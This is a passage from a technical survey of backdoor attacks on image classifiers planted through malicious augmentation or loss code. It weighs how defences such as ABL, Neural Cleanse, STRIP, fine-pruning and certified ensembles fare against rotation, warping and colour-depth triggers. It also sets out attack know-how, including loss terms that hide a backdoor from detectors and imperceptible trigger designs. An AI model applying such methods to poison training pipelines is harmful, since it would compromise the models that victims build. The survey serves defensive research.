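Defences that isolate suspicious examples and unlearn them assume that the attacker put poisoned examples in the dataset before training. Against rotation, the result would depend largely on how the program records the examples it isolates. If it records file numbers, the 500 files it sets aside will come back in the next epoch as roughly 450 upright pictures and 50 rotated ones, and the model would mostly unlearn correct answers. If it saves the altered copies with their altered labels, it would probably have isolated rotated pictures of class 0, and unlearning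 them might work even while the augmentation routine supplied about 5,000 more per epoch. Li and colleagues ran their attacks without data augmentation, which they say hinders the backdoor, so their experiments don't settle this.

ABL should do worse against Flareon, where every class is a target. Unlearning a warped image of a cat would weaken the link between the warp and the label "cat", but it would also weaken the model's ability to recognise cats.

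CBD, short for Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense, uses two networks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, train the first for only about five epochs, long enough to learn the backdoor but not much else, and then freeze it. They train the second to have representations as independent as possible from the first's, and weight each example by

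w(x) = ℓ₁(x) / (ℓ₁(x) + ℓ₂(x))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the losses of the two networks. A poisoned picture with a loss of 0.01 on the first network and 2 on the second gets a weight of about 0.005. A clean picture with a loss of 1.5 on both gets 0.5, a hundred times as much. The defender keeps only the second network.

Zhang and colleagues put attacks on the training process out of scope, but CBD may still handle rotation better than ABL. It can weight each copy as it arrives, without needing a record of which files were bad. This avoids the repeated-exposure problem if both networks receive the same altered copy. Under Flareon, the first network would presumably learn the warps and give low weights to about 80% of each batch. The second would learn mainly from the unwarped fifth, which would change each epoch. That might be enough, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

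### Planting a backdoor for defence

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, do without any search for poison. Their defence, PDB, plants a second backdoor that the defender controls:

1. The defender takes a small set of clean pictures and adds a patch to each, with pixel values outside the range that an ordinary picture can contain.
2. They shift each label by one, so that class 3 becomes class 4 and class 9 becomes class 0.
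3. They train the model on the suspect dataset and the patched pictures together, giving the patched ones extra weight if necessary.
4. In use, they add the patch to every incoming picture and shift the model's answer back by one.

When a picture of class 3 carries the attacker's trigger, the two backdoors compete. If the defender's patch has the stronger effect, the model outputs 4, which the defender converts back to 3. Wei and colleagues want the patch to dominate, and they count on the attacker not knowing it and the defender controlling training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) groups PDB with ABL as defences that perform better by assuming a stronger defender.

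An attacker in the augmentation code takes back some of that control. The training data should contain no picture with both triggers, but if the defender adds patched pictures before augmentation, the malicious routine will rotate some of them and relabel them class 0. This trains the model to predict the attacker's class for rotated pictures even when the patch is present. Wei and colleagues even suggest using augmentation to strengthen the defensive backdoor. The damage might be limited, because the routine would rotate the patch along with the picture, whereas in use the defender adds the patch last and it stays upright. PDB is more likely to work if the patched pictures bypass the routine.

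### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works on the finished model, so the insertion route matters much less. Neural Cleanse, a standard method from 2019, takes each class t in turn and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that would send clean pictures to that class:

minimise ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ|m|

The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, and the last term penalises large masks. For most classes, the mask has to cover a lot of the picture. If nine classes need about 100 pixels and the tenth needs 20, the tenth stands out and is probably the target.

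Neural Cleanse should miss a rotation trigger, unless the empty corners left by the rotation act as a patch. Its search is better suited to the generator attack, which adds an ordinary pattern, but that pattern appears only on zeros during training and may not work on other digits. The comparison between classes should fail against Flareon, because even if the search found a small trigger for "cat", it could find one just as small for each of the other nine classes, and none would stand out.

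UNICORN, a later method, widens the search by learning a transformation of the picture, looking for a pattern in the transformed version and mapping the result back to pixels. It can represent more kinds of trigger, including some warps, but by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's count it requires two additional models, four objectives to optimise and 744 lines of custom code. It is hard to predict whether UNICORN would learn a transformation as far-reaching as a 45° rotation.

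BAN (2024) relies less on the form of the trigger. It disturbs the network's neurons in the way that raises the loss most, then checks whether the network misclassifies clean pictures mostly as one class, as backdoored models tend to do. A rotation backdoor with one target class could well show this pattern. Flareon has ten target classes, so the errors might spread across classes as they would in a clean model.

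### Repairing the model, and how a repair can backfire

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. The four methods below start from the trained model, so they don't directly depend on how the backdoor was inserted.

- Fine-Pruning runs clean pictures through the model, removes neurons that stay inactive, and then trains the model a little more on clean data. It needs the backdoor to sit in neurons that clean pictures rarely use.
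- Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disturbs neurons slightly and removes the ones where a small disturbance does the most harm. It needs those sensitive neurons to be the ones that carry the backdoor.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures. It then trains the original to respond to the same parts of each picture as the copy does, which helps only if fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the copy.
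- I-BAU alternates between finding one small change δ that makes the model misclassify many pictures and training the model to resist it. It needs the trigger to resemble a change of that kind.

In symbols, I-BAU looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over small δ of the average of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

A rotation changes too many pixels to count as a small δ. I-BAU might still remove a backdoor triggered by rotation if training against small changes also disturbs the neurons that respond to rotation. The form of the trigger clearly affects how well these methods work. In tests in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), which proposes a newer repair method, I-BAU nearly eliminated a backdoor triggered by a faint warp but left one triggered by sunglasses almost intact.

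Flareon's backdoor may be hard to remove by pruning. Most of the training pictures contain the warps, so the neurons that respond to them may also help classify clean pictures, and removing those neurons would lower clean accuracy.

All four methods need clean pictures. Abad and colleagues call a trusted clean set a standard assumption in the literature, and papers generally treat cleanness as a property of the files. But a fine-tuning script may well reuse the training loader, and if that loader contains the malicious routine, it will poison the clean pictures after reading them from disk and before they reach the model.

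Suppose a defender fine-tunes a model on 2,500 trusted pictures for ten epochs, and the augmentation routine rotates and relabels a tenth of them each time. The model then trains on about 250 poisoned pictures per epoch, or 2,500 in total, all carrying the backdoor that the defender is trying to remove. The fine-tuning could plant the backdoor again, or even plant one in a clean model that came from elsewhere.

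This is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental finding. The nearest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who deliberately contaminated the clean set of 1,000 traffic-sign pictures they used to repair a model. The model's backdoor worked 97.4% of the time before repair. I-BAU cut this to 12.58% with a fully clean set, but only to 81.82% when eight of the 1,000 pictures were poisoned. The repair step of Neural Cleanse was less sensitive, but 30 poisoned pictures still raised the rate from 18.83% to 62.67%. A routine that alters a tenth of what it loads would poison about 100 pictures in a set of that size in every epoch. The experiment makes it plausible that such a routine would re-plant the backdoor, but it doesn't show what a rotation routine would do, because it used BadNets with poison saved in the set.

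In Fine-Pruning, the rotated pictures would keep the backdoor's neurons active, so the defender would mistake those neurons for useful ones and keep them. In NAD, the copy of the network that guides the repair would also learn the backdoor.

The defender can easily take this precaution by loading the repair pictures with separate, trusted code that reads the file and applies no augmentation. Training programs often load test pictures that way already, so some defenders would avoid the problem without meaning to.

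### Screening pictures in use

STRIP blends a picture with several clean ones and checks how much the model's predictions vary. A blend of a ship and a frog should give an uncertain prediction, but if the ship carries a corner patch, the patch may survive the blending and the model may still predict the target class. STRIP measures the variation with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i, and flags the picture if the entropy is low. A prediction that puts 99% on one of ten classes has an entropy of about 0.08, and one split equally between three classes has an entropy of 1.10.

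STRIP can therefore detect a trigger only if the trigger still works after the blend. A rotation probably won't, since the second picture is upright and fills in the empty corners. Flareon's slight warp should be lost even more easily. In both cases the model's predictions would be as uncertain as they are for a blended clean picture, and STRIP would not flag the input.

SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by 2, 3 and so on, capping them at maximum brightness. Predictions for clean pictures tend to change as detail is lost, while predictions for triggered ones tend to stay the same. Brightening doesn't undo a rotation, and black corners stay black, so SCALE-UP may catch this trigger. It is less promising against the generator attack on MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white. Clean digits would hardly change either, and might be flagged by mistake.

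BadExpert (2024) copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on a few clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets its ordinary task but ideally keeps the backdoor. If the original and the copy agree about an incoming picture, the picture most likely has a trigger. BadExpert assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like, so it may well work for rotation. The re-planting problem would even help, because a malicious routine in the loader would refresh the backdoor in the copy. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* describes Confusion Training as using similar wrong labels during training to find poisoned examples in the training set. Confusion Training should fail when the stored set contains none.

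### Certificates

The defences so far rely on regularities in how backdoors behave. A certificate is a proof that an attacker who stays within a stated limit can't change a prediction. The simplest kind uses a vote over partitions of the data.

A defender could divide the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by file number into 250 groups of 200 and train a separate model on each group. Suppose that for one test picture, 150 models vote "ship", 60 vote "truck" and the other 40 split their votes among the remaining classes. An attacker who alters one training picture affects only the group that contains it, so they can switch at most one vote. Each switch from "ship" to "truck" cuts the lead of 90 by two, so "ship" still leads by 106 to 104 after 44 switches, and the vote is tied after 45. The certificate therefore guarantees this prediction against any alteration of up to 44 training pictures,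 whatever the trigger or the new labels. The guarantee also applies when the test picture has a trigger on it, in which case the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given without the poison.

The proof relies on at least 206 of the 250 models having trained on data the attacker never touched. If every group loads its pictures through the same malicious augmentation code, no such models exist. At p = 0.1, the code alters about 20 of the 200 pictures in each group in every epoch, and all 250 votes are open to the attacker. The theorem is still true, but its premise no longer holds and it guarantees nothing. (The ensemble might resist the attack anyway, but only in the way an ordinary model might.)

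The defender could recover a guarantee by varying the code. With ten independently written augmentation packages, each used for 25 groups, one malicious package could switch 25 votes, and "ship" would still win by 125 to 85. This requires the packages to be truly independent, which is hard to achieve when so many of them call the same image libraries.

RAB adds random noise to the training data, trains an ensemble of 1,000 models and derives a limit below which the attacker's changes cannot alter the prediction. This guarantee suits attacks that add faint patterns to a few pictures. A rotation changes nearly every pixel, so a routine that rotates pictures in every epoch would far exceed any such limit. If augmentation runs after the noise step, the proof also doesn't cover the attack.

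A detector's certificate can also depend on the augmentation code. *CBD* (2023), unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' method of the same name, certifies a test for backdoored models and calibrates it on a small number of benign ones. A defender who trained the calibration models with malicious augmentation code would calibrate the test on backdoored models.

### Predictions by defence and attack

Every entry is a prediction from the conditions above. For certificates, "expected to fail" means that the guarantee lapses.

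| Defence | Rotation or other simple transformation | Generator (DAGAN) | AugMix | Flareon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on stored files (Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, Meta-Sift) | Expected to fail: the files are clean | Expected to fail: the poison first exists in the generator's output | Expected to fail: no picture carries the trigger, even after augmentation | Expected to fail: the files are clean, and in memory most pictures are warped |
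| ABL | Cannot say: depends on whether it saves altered copies or file numbers | Cannot say: same doubt as for rotation | Expected to fail: without a trigger, no picture should have a telltale low loss | Expected to fail: every class is a target |
| CBD, with two networks | May survive: it can weight each copy as it loads | May survive: the pattern is easy to learn early | Cannot say: weighting would upset the matched gradients by an unknown amount | Cannot say: it would have to learn mainly from the unwarped fifth |
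| PDB | May survive, if the patched pictures bypass the routine | May survive, on the same condition | Cannot say: the attack's surrogate would not include the defensive backdoor | Cannot say: a warp on 80% of pictures may overpower the patch |
| Neural Cleanse | Expected to fail, unless empty corners act as a patch | Cannot say: a small pattern, but only on zeros | Cannot say: the pattern fills the picture, though part of it may be enough | Expected to fail: no class stands out |
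| UNICORN and BAN | Cannot say: UNICORN may not find a rotation, BAN may not need to | May survive: an added pattern and one target | May survive: an added pattern and one target | Cannot say: ten targets may hide one another |
| Repair with a trusted loader (Fine-Pruning, ANP, NAD, I-BAU) | May survive: the route no longer matters | May survive: the trigger is an ordinary pattern | May survive: a few batches planted the backdoor | Cannot say: the warps may share neurons with ordinary features |
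| The same repair through the malicious routine | Expected to fail: the routine plants the backdoor again | Expected to fail: the generator does the same | Cannot say: the surrogate may no longer resemble the repaired model | Expected to fail: most repair pictures would carry a warp |
| STRIP | Expected to fail: blending hides the rotation | Cannot say: the pattern may work only on zeros | Cannot say: blending weakens the pattern | Expected to fail: blending hides the warp |
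| SCALE-UP | May survive: brightening leaves the rotation in place | Expected to fail on MNIST: clean digits hardly change either | Cannot say: brightening may wash out the pattern | Cannot say: brightening may wash out a slight warp |
| BadExpert | May survive: it needs no particular kind of trigger | May survive: same reason | May survive, if the backdoor outlasts the fine-tuning | Cannot say: the copy may lose the warps along with the classes |
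| Certificates (partition votes, RAB) | Expected to fail: every model loads the same code | Expected to fail: every model trains on the same generator's output | Expected to fail: the routine can act on every model's batches | Expected to fail: the routine warps pictures in every partition |

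## Direct tests of defences on transformation triggers and poisoned training code

Few researchers have tested these predictions directly. The most detailed tests of rotation triggers put the rotated pictures in the stored dataset, and the most detailed test of malicious training code uses an ordinary patch as the trigger. Only *Flareon* combines a transformation trigger with malicious augmentation code and tests defences against the attack.

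### Rotated pictures saved to disk

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022; not the Wu and colleagues behind BackdoorBench), in *Just Rotate it*, planted backdoors by adding rotated and relabelled pictures to a dataset. Their main datasets were GTSRB, which has about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and a set of 10,000 photographs of 100 people's faces. The attacker can't touch the training code and knows nothing about the model. Only four stop signs, rotated by 45° and labelled as 20 km/h speed limits, made the model misread 69% of stop signs rotated the same way.

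Wu, Wang and colleagues rotated a wider photograph and then cropped it, so that the empty corners left by rotation could not act as a trigger. Their results are therefore about rotation itself.

They tried four defences against triggers of 45° and 90°, with 0.3% of the traffic signs poisoned (about 118 pictures) or 0.1% of the faces (10 pictures). In the table, "caught" is the percentage of poisoned or triggered pictures the defence flagged, and "lost" is the percentage of clean pictures it wrongly flagged. Neural Cleanse reports an anomaly index for each model, with an alarm threshold of 2.

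| Data and trigger | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP caught / lost | Spectral Signatures caught / lost | Activation Clustering caught / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, 45° | 1.01 | 9.65 / 10.00 | 76.75 / 17.80 | 79.82 / 39.91 |
| Signs, 90° | 1.03 | 10.47 / 10.00 | 74.70 / 17.81 | 59.49 / 38.35 |
| Faces, 45° | 0.09 | 1.96 / 10.00 | 4.00 / 15.01 | 76.00 / 13.98 |
| Faces, 90° | 0.72 | 0.00 / 10.00 | 40.00 / 14.97 | 40.00 / 13.94 |

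Neural Cleanse detected none of the four backdoored models, and the patterns it reconstructed did not look like triggers. This is expected for a method that searches for a small patch.

On traffic signs, STRIP did no better than flagging a tenth of all pictures at random. On faces it did worse, because blending made the model's predictions less certain for triggered pictures than for clean ones. STRIP uses only the finished model and incoming pictures, so it should also fail against a rotation backdoor planted by augmentation code.

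The two filters caught far more, but their results varied widely between training runs, even when only the random seed changed. With the 90° trigger on faces, Spectral Signatures found no poison in three of five runs. After filtering, the attack success rate averaged about 57%, but probably none of the five models was near that figure. Three models with the backdoor at its full strength of 96% and two with almost no backdoor would give the same average. A defender normally trains only one model and can't tell from the outside whether it still has a strong backdoor.

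Activation Clustering behaved the same way on traffic signs. It caught over 98% of the poison in four runs and none in the fifth, which left an average attack success rate of about 15%. The paper's text reports this result for the 90° trigger, but those five runs would average about 79% of the poison caught, which fits the 45° row of the table much better. The 59% in the 90° row looks more like the average of three runs that caught nearly all the poison and two that caught none.

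Even the good runs discarded many clean images. Activation Clustering threw out more than 15,000 clean traffic signs while looking for 118 poisoned ones. On faces, Spectral Signatures was set to remove 1.5 × 10 = 15 pictures per class, or 1,500 pictures across 100 classes, to find ten poisoned ones. On traffic signs, removing three quarters of the poison only cut attack success from the low sixties to about 42%, because some 30 rotated signs remained.

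These tests are close to the best case for a filter, because the poisoned images were on disk, where the filter could examine them. Wu, Wang and colleagues have shown that even in this case, rotation triggers make filtering unreliable, at least at low poisoning rates.

### Rotating the training pictures as a defence

Wu, Wang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary rotation during training weakens the backdoor. They rotated every training picture, including the poisoned ones, by a random angle drawn uniformly from a fixed range, and left the labels unchanged. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with 1% of the data poisoned and triggers applied to pictures from all classes.

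| Random rotation in training | Signs, 30° trigger | Signs, 45° | Signs, 90° | Faces, 30° | Faces, 45° | Faces, 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.54 | 80.68 | 80.54 | 95.30 | 99.70 | 99.80 |
| Up to 15° either way | 59.54 | 82.42 | 82.23 | 88.20 | 98.80 | 100.00 |
| Up to 30° | 0.98 | 52.05 | 82.28 | 53.10 | 95.90 | 99.80 |
| Up to 45° | 0.56 | 0.81 | 73.61 | 22.50 | 58.40 | 99.50 |

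On traffic signs, training with rotations appears to work very well as a defence when the rotation range includes the trigger angle, and it barely reduced clean accuracy. It was much weaker on faces, where more than half of the 45° triggers still worked after training with rotations of up to 45°. Triggers outside the range mostly kept working. In one test with only stop signs poisoned, training with rotations of up to 30° raised the success rate of a 90° trigger from 86% to 97%.

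The good results on traffic signs also depend on testing only the angle the attacker used in training. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested the models at 5° intervals through a full rotation. Without the defence, the model with a 30° trigger was vulnerable between 25° and 45°, meaning at least half the attacks succeeded at those angles. After training with rotations of up to 45°, the 30° trigger almost never worked, but the model was now vulnerable between 65° and 80°, where attack success peaked at about 60%.

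Adding up the angles explains most of this. Clean pictures reach the model at angles from −45° to 45°. A poisoned picture starts at 30° and gets the same random turn, so it ends between −15° and 75°. Where the two ranges overlap, correctly labelled pictures far outnumber the poisoned ones and the model learns the right answer. Between 45° and 75°, every picture the model sees is poisoned. For a 90° trigger, the poisoned range runs from 45° to 135°, and the measured range of vulnerable angles did widen, from 75–110° to 60–135°.

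The angles add in the same way if a malicious augmentation routine does the poisoning, because the order of two rotations doesn't change their total. An attacker who knew the victim's range could use a larger angle at test time than in training. The experiment can't show whether the protection inside the range would hold at the poisoning rates that augmentation code can reach, which may be ten times higher.

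Training with rotations of up to 180 degrees covers every trigger angle, and it reduced attack success to nearly zero at all of them. But some traffic signs, such as left and right arrows, change meaning when rotated, and Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that such training usually lowers clean accuracy. They add that an attacker could combine the rotation trigger with a patch.

Rotation augmentation largely failed as a defence for object detectors, which find and label objects within a larger scene. The attack made a detector label a bottle tilted by 30° as a person. Training with rotations of up to 45° only lowered the attack's success rate from 99.1% to 96.2%, while the share of upright bottles the detector recognised fell from 85.2% to 45.4%. This is probably because augmentation rotates the whole scene, so the bottle stays tilted relative to its background and the detector can still use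 that difference.

### Repairing a model with a rotation or shift trigger

Backdoors triggered by rotation also resist methods that repair the trained model. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used two triggers, a 16° anticlockwise rotation and a shift of six pixels to the right, and poisoned 5% of the stored data. The attack also rotated all the other training pictures by random angles of up to 10° (or shifted them by up to three pixels) and kept their labels. The previous experiment used the same method as a defence. Here the range was too small to include the trigger, so the model learned to ignore other rotations and respond to the trigger angle, although nearby angles still set off the backdoor fairly often.

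Both triggers worked more than 99.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues then tried to repair the traffic-sign models:

- Fine-tuning on its own had little effect on attack success, even after 30 epochs.
- Pruning reduced attack success substantially only after removing more than 95% of the units it targets, which also ruined clean accuracy.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) left attack success at 99.99% for both triggers. It cut a BadNets backdoor in the same setting to 0.21%.
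- Mode connectivity repair, which trains a path of weights between two models on clean data and picks a model partway along it, left 62% for rotation and 64% for the shift. It cut BadNets to 0.14%.

This failure is more convincing than most in the literature because the BadNets results show that Xu and colleagues had both methods working properly. NAD's failure is unsurprising, since it relies on fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor first, and fine-tuning barely weakened it. Presumably, training on upright pictures with correct labels does little to change how the model classifies tilted ones.

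These methods start from a finished model, so the result is also relevant to augmentation attacks. Repair with a trusted loader seemed as though it might work against a rotation attack, but that now seems too optimistic for fine-tuning, pruning and NAD. The backdoors of Rance and colleagues may be easier to remove, because none of their attacks includes correctly labelled rotated pictures. Neither study reports fine-tuning on clean pictures rotated by random angles, an obvious next step that would combine the two defences.

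Xu and colleagues also applied Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, which looks for the region of a picture that determines the model's answer. Both located the BadNets patch but found nothing meaningful when the trigger was a rotation or shift. This evidence is weaker because Xu and colleagues judged the results by looking at example pictures and gave no detection rates.

### Changing the picture before the model sees it

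BATT grew out of a proposed defence. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) observed that many backdoors fail when the trigger at test time differs from the one used in training. They proposed flipping or shrinking every input image x, so that the model classifies the transformed image T(x). The defender doesn't need clean data or access to the model's weights.

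Rotating input images could either counter a rotation trigger or activate it. Turning a triggered image back by 16° would remove the trigger, but the defender doesn't know the angle, and turning clean images by 16° in the wrong direction would activate the backdoor in all of them. Milder processing had limited effect when Wu, Wang and colleagues tested it on photographs of a real stop sign taken at several angles. Heavy compression or noise lowered attack success by no more than about ten points, while blurring lowered it by roughly 30.

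*Lite-BD* (2026) describes a preliminary test of ten operations that each change a picture and then try to restore it, including rotating it by 15° and then rotating it back. Shrinking and enlarging the picture reduced attack success the most on average across five attacks, including BadNets. The test used 100 pictures, so each one counted for a percentage point, and none of the attacks has a rotation trigger. There is little reason to expect rotating the picture and then rotating it back to help against such a trigger, because this leaves the picture at the angle it came in at, with the trigger still in place.

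The most encouraging recent result comes from *REFINE* (2025). This defence trains a network to redraw each incoming picture and changes which output stands for which class, so the backdoored model performs a somewhat different task. In tests on BATT, REFINE cut attack success from at least 99.99% to between 0.1% and 3.4%. BDMAE, which looks for small suspicious regions and repaints them, left attack success at about 100%. BTI-DBF(P), which reconstructs the trigger and trains a generator to remove it, left it between 3.6% and 98.7%.

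REFINE's success suggests that a defence can work against a transformation trigger without assuming anything about the trigger's form. BDMAE's failure is expected, since it was designed for patches. The usual caution about who ran the test applies to both the attack papers and *REFINE*, because researchers have a reason to show their own attack or defence succeeding. The attacker in these tests also had not designed BATT to evade REFINE. Still, REFINE works on a finished model, so its success might well carry over to a rotation backdoor from augmentation code, provided that the pictures used to train the redrawing network don't pass through the same code.

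### Flareon's own tests

Of these studies, only the 2022 preprint of *Flareon* tested defences against backdoors planted by malicious augmentation code. It tested Fine-Pruning, STRIP and Neural Cleanse, and describes the attack as effective against them. It presents the results as plots, without tables of detection rates, so a small advantage for a defence would be hard to distinguish from none.

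Flareon's simpler version chooses its warps at random, while an adaptive version adjusts them during training, within a limit on how far they may bend the picture. The learned warps were easier for Neural Cleanse to flag than the random ones. An attacker who tunes the trigger for effect may therefore make the model easier to identify. The prediction that Neural Cleanse would simply fail against Flareon was too sweeping. The code repository for *Flareon* also includes a version with a single target class. That class could stand out, which would remove the main reason for expecting Neural Cleanse to fail.

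An appendix covers two defences that come with guarantees, randomised smoothing and RAB. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, which protects against small changes to pixel values. Neither defence gave useful protection in the experiments. Flareon still succeeded 97–99% of the time under randomised smoothing, and robust accuracy with RAB was only 4–10%. Neither guarantee should be expected to cover a warp, because moving an edge by a pixel or two can look harmless but greatly change the values of the pixels along it.

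The journal version, published in December 2025, claims resilience to a wide range of defences and cites ABL, NAD, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and I-BAU, but the citations alone don't show that the attack was tested against them. The preprint has no results for these four, and the repository's instructions cover training and evaluating the attack but no defence. One experiment would settle whether ABL fails against Flareon as predicted.

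### Malicious loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov sorted 18 defences into three groups: those that search for input changes, those that look for anomalies in the model's behaviour, and those that limit the influence of unusual training examples. They ran one defence from each group. Their loss code planted a backdoor that made a network trained on ImageNet label any picture with a small pattern on it as a hen.

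Neural Cleanse easily found the trigger pattern, and SentiNet showed that the model relied on the part of the picture containing it. So hiding the poison in training code did not by itself protect the backdoor from defences that examine the finished model, at least when the trigger was a patch. This supports the view that the way a backdoor is inserted has little effect on such defences.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested an attacker who knows which defence will be used. They added a term to the loss code that penalised the model for showing the signs that the defence is designed to detect. Neural Cleanse could then no longer distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, and SentiNet no longer detected any special attention to the pattern. The backdoor still worked more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. Evading Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy on the ordinary task by 0.9 points,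 and evading SentiNet lowered it by 0.3.

An augmentation attacker would find this harder to copy. Loss code can access the model and calculate how each change in the weights affects the defence. Augmentation code normally receives only pictures and labels, so it would have to estimate these effects on a surrogate model. These results show what an adaptive attacker can do with access to the model during training, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker who can only alter pictures.

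The third test comes closest to changing the insertion route and nothing else. Gradient shaping limits how much any one example can move the weights. It shrinks each gradient g to a maximum length S and adds random noise:

g′ = clip(g, S) + noise

With S = 10 and a noise level of 0.05, this stopped an attack that poisoned 1% of the stored data, while the model kept 66% accuracy on its main task. When the loss code planted the same backdoor, the backdoor still worked 99.15% of the time, with no further loss of accuracy.

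Gradient shaping relies on poisoned examples being rare, but the loss code adds a backdoor term to every batch. The comparison therefore varies the amount of poison as well as the route, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect that a version attacking only some batches would be easier to suppress. Still, the ability to add more poison is one advantage an attacker gains by getting into the code. Flareon should also defeat gradient shaping because it warps 80% of the pictures in each batch. It is harder to predict whether the ten-batch AugMix attack would.

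Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue, but did not test, that the attack evades the other 15 defences. They say they could evade methods based on a model's internal activations, such as Activation Clustering, in much the same way as SentiNet. They also point out that some detectors must learn from examples of poisoned inputs, which the victim of a code attack doesn't have. Training a comparison model on clean data doesn't help if the same code trains it. However, three experiments don't establish the broad claim that the attack evades all known defences, and the 18 defences date from 2020 or earlier.

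They propose a defence of their own, based on the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the input pictures to the loss. Training software builds this graph in order to calculate gradients. The malicious loss code has to run the model again on the triggered copies, and each extra run adds branches. The defence has three steps:

1. An expert builds the graph for an honest version of the model and checks it.
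2. The model's publisher signs the graph and releases it with the code.
3. During training, a program compares the current graph with the signed one and raises an alarm if they differ.

The program has to make the comparison in every iteration, because an attack on a few batches can be enough. Counting the loss functions isn't enough, since malicious code can calculate a loss without calling one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype and showed that the graphs of a normal and an attacked network look different, but they don't report detection or false alarm rates.

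The method assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and that nobody has tampered with the signed graph. An augmentation attack violates the first assumption. It alters the images before the model receives them, and the model processes a rotated cat through the same operations as an upright one. The AugMix attack does calculate gradients, but it does so on its surrogate, outside the graph of the victim's model. All four augmentation attacks should therefore pass the check. The method remains a sensible precaution against malicious loss code, the threat it was designed for.

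### Tested and untested pairs

The grid below shows how the defences performed against the attacks in these studies. Percentages are attack success rates after the defence unless the cell gives another measure, and a dash means that none of the studies reports a result for the pair. The second column of results contains only dashes because none of the studies tests a defence against the rotation, generator or AugMix attacks of Rance and colleagues. For defences applied to a finished model, results against the rotation attack can be estimated with fair confidence from the column to the left. The grid has no comparable results for the generator and AugMix attacks.

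| Defence | Rotated or shifted pictures in stored data | Rotation, generator or AugMix attack in augmentation code | Flareon | Patch planted by loss code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Erratic: caught 4–77% of the poison on average | – | – | – |
| Activation Clustering | Erratic: caught 40–80% on average | – | – | – |
| ABL | – | – | Cited in the journal version, no result in the preprint | – |
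| Random rotation in training | Worked on signs for angles within its range, but moved the vulnerable angles | – | – | – |
| Gradient shaping | – | – | – | Failed: 99.15% |
| Neural Cleanse | Missed all four rotation models with an index | – | Plots only: learned warps easier to flag than random ones | Found the patch until the attacker adapted |
| SentiNet | Found no meaningful region | – | – | Found the patch until the attacker adapted |
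| Fine-tuning | Little effect | – | – | – |
| Pruning or Fine-Pruning | Worked only at a ruinous cost in accuracy | – | Plots only: attack reported as effective | – |
| NAD | Failed: 99.99% | – | Cited, no result in the preprint | – |
| Mode connectivity repair | Partial: 62–64% | – | – | – |
| ANP and I-BAU | – | – | Cited, no result in the preprint | – |
| STRIP | Failed: caught 0–10% | – | Plots only: attack reported as effective | – |
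| BDMAE | Failed: about 100% | – | – | – |
| BTI-DBF(P) | Erratic: 3.6–98.7% | – | – | – |
| REFINE | Worked: 0.1–3.4% | – | – | – |
| Randomised smoothing | – | – | Failed: 97–99% | – |
| RAB | – | – | Failed: robust accuracy of 4–10% | – |
| Trusted computational graph | – | – | – | Graphs visibly differed, no detection rate |
| Meta-Sift, CBD, PDB, UNICORN, BAN, SCALE-UP, BadExpert | – | – | – | – |

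## Benchmark results on warping and colour triggers

Most of the evidence on recent defences such as PDB, Meta-Sift and BadExpert comes from benchmarks, which run many defences against the same list of attacks. Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench covers 20 attacks and 32 defences at five poisoning rates, in 11,492 combinations. It includes Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's loss-code attack, but no rotation trigger or augmentation attack. The nearest substitutes are WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and BPP, which reduces the number of colours in it.

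### How the two triggers work

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp every triggered picture with the same smooth field of small displacements, M. To build M, they move each point in a 4 × 4 control grid by a random amount and interpolate between the points to get a displacement for every pixel. They stop the field from reaching outside the picture, which avoids the empty edges that a rotation can leave. They rejected rotation and similar changes as triggers because a photograph taken from another viewpoint can look just like a transformed one.

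Training on clean and warped pictures alone gave an effective backdoor, but the models learned pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse caught them easily. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a third kind of training picture. For each picture x with label y, the attacker picks one of three options at random:

- with probability 0.7, leave x and y alone
- with probability 0.1, warp x with M and change the label to the target class
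- with probability 0.2, warp x with M plus random noise and keep the label y.

The third option teaches the model to ignore every warp except M. BATT later did the same with rotations. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.55% of the time, clean accuracy was 94.15%, and the model correctly classified 93.55% of pictures with other warps. The method needs only pictures and labels, so an augmentation routine with access to the labels could carry it out.

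BPP, short for bits per pixel, takes advantage of people's poor eye for small changes in colour depth. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, store each colour channel in 5 bits instead of the usual 8, which cuts it from 256 possible values to 32. A pixel value x becomes

T(x) = 255 × round(31x/255)/31

A value of 100, for example, gives 31 × 100/255 = 12.16, which rounds to 12 and converts back to 98.7. Rounding changes no value by more than about 4. To prevent visible bands of colour, the attack then applies dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours. When people tried to tell triggered pictures from originals, they were wrong about 49.4% of the BPP pictures and 30.9% of the WaNet ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

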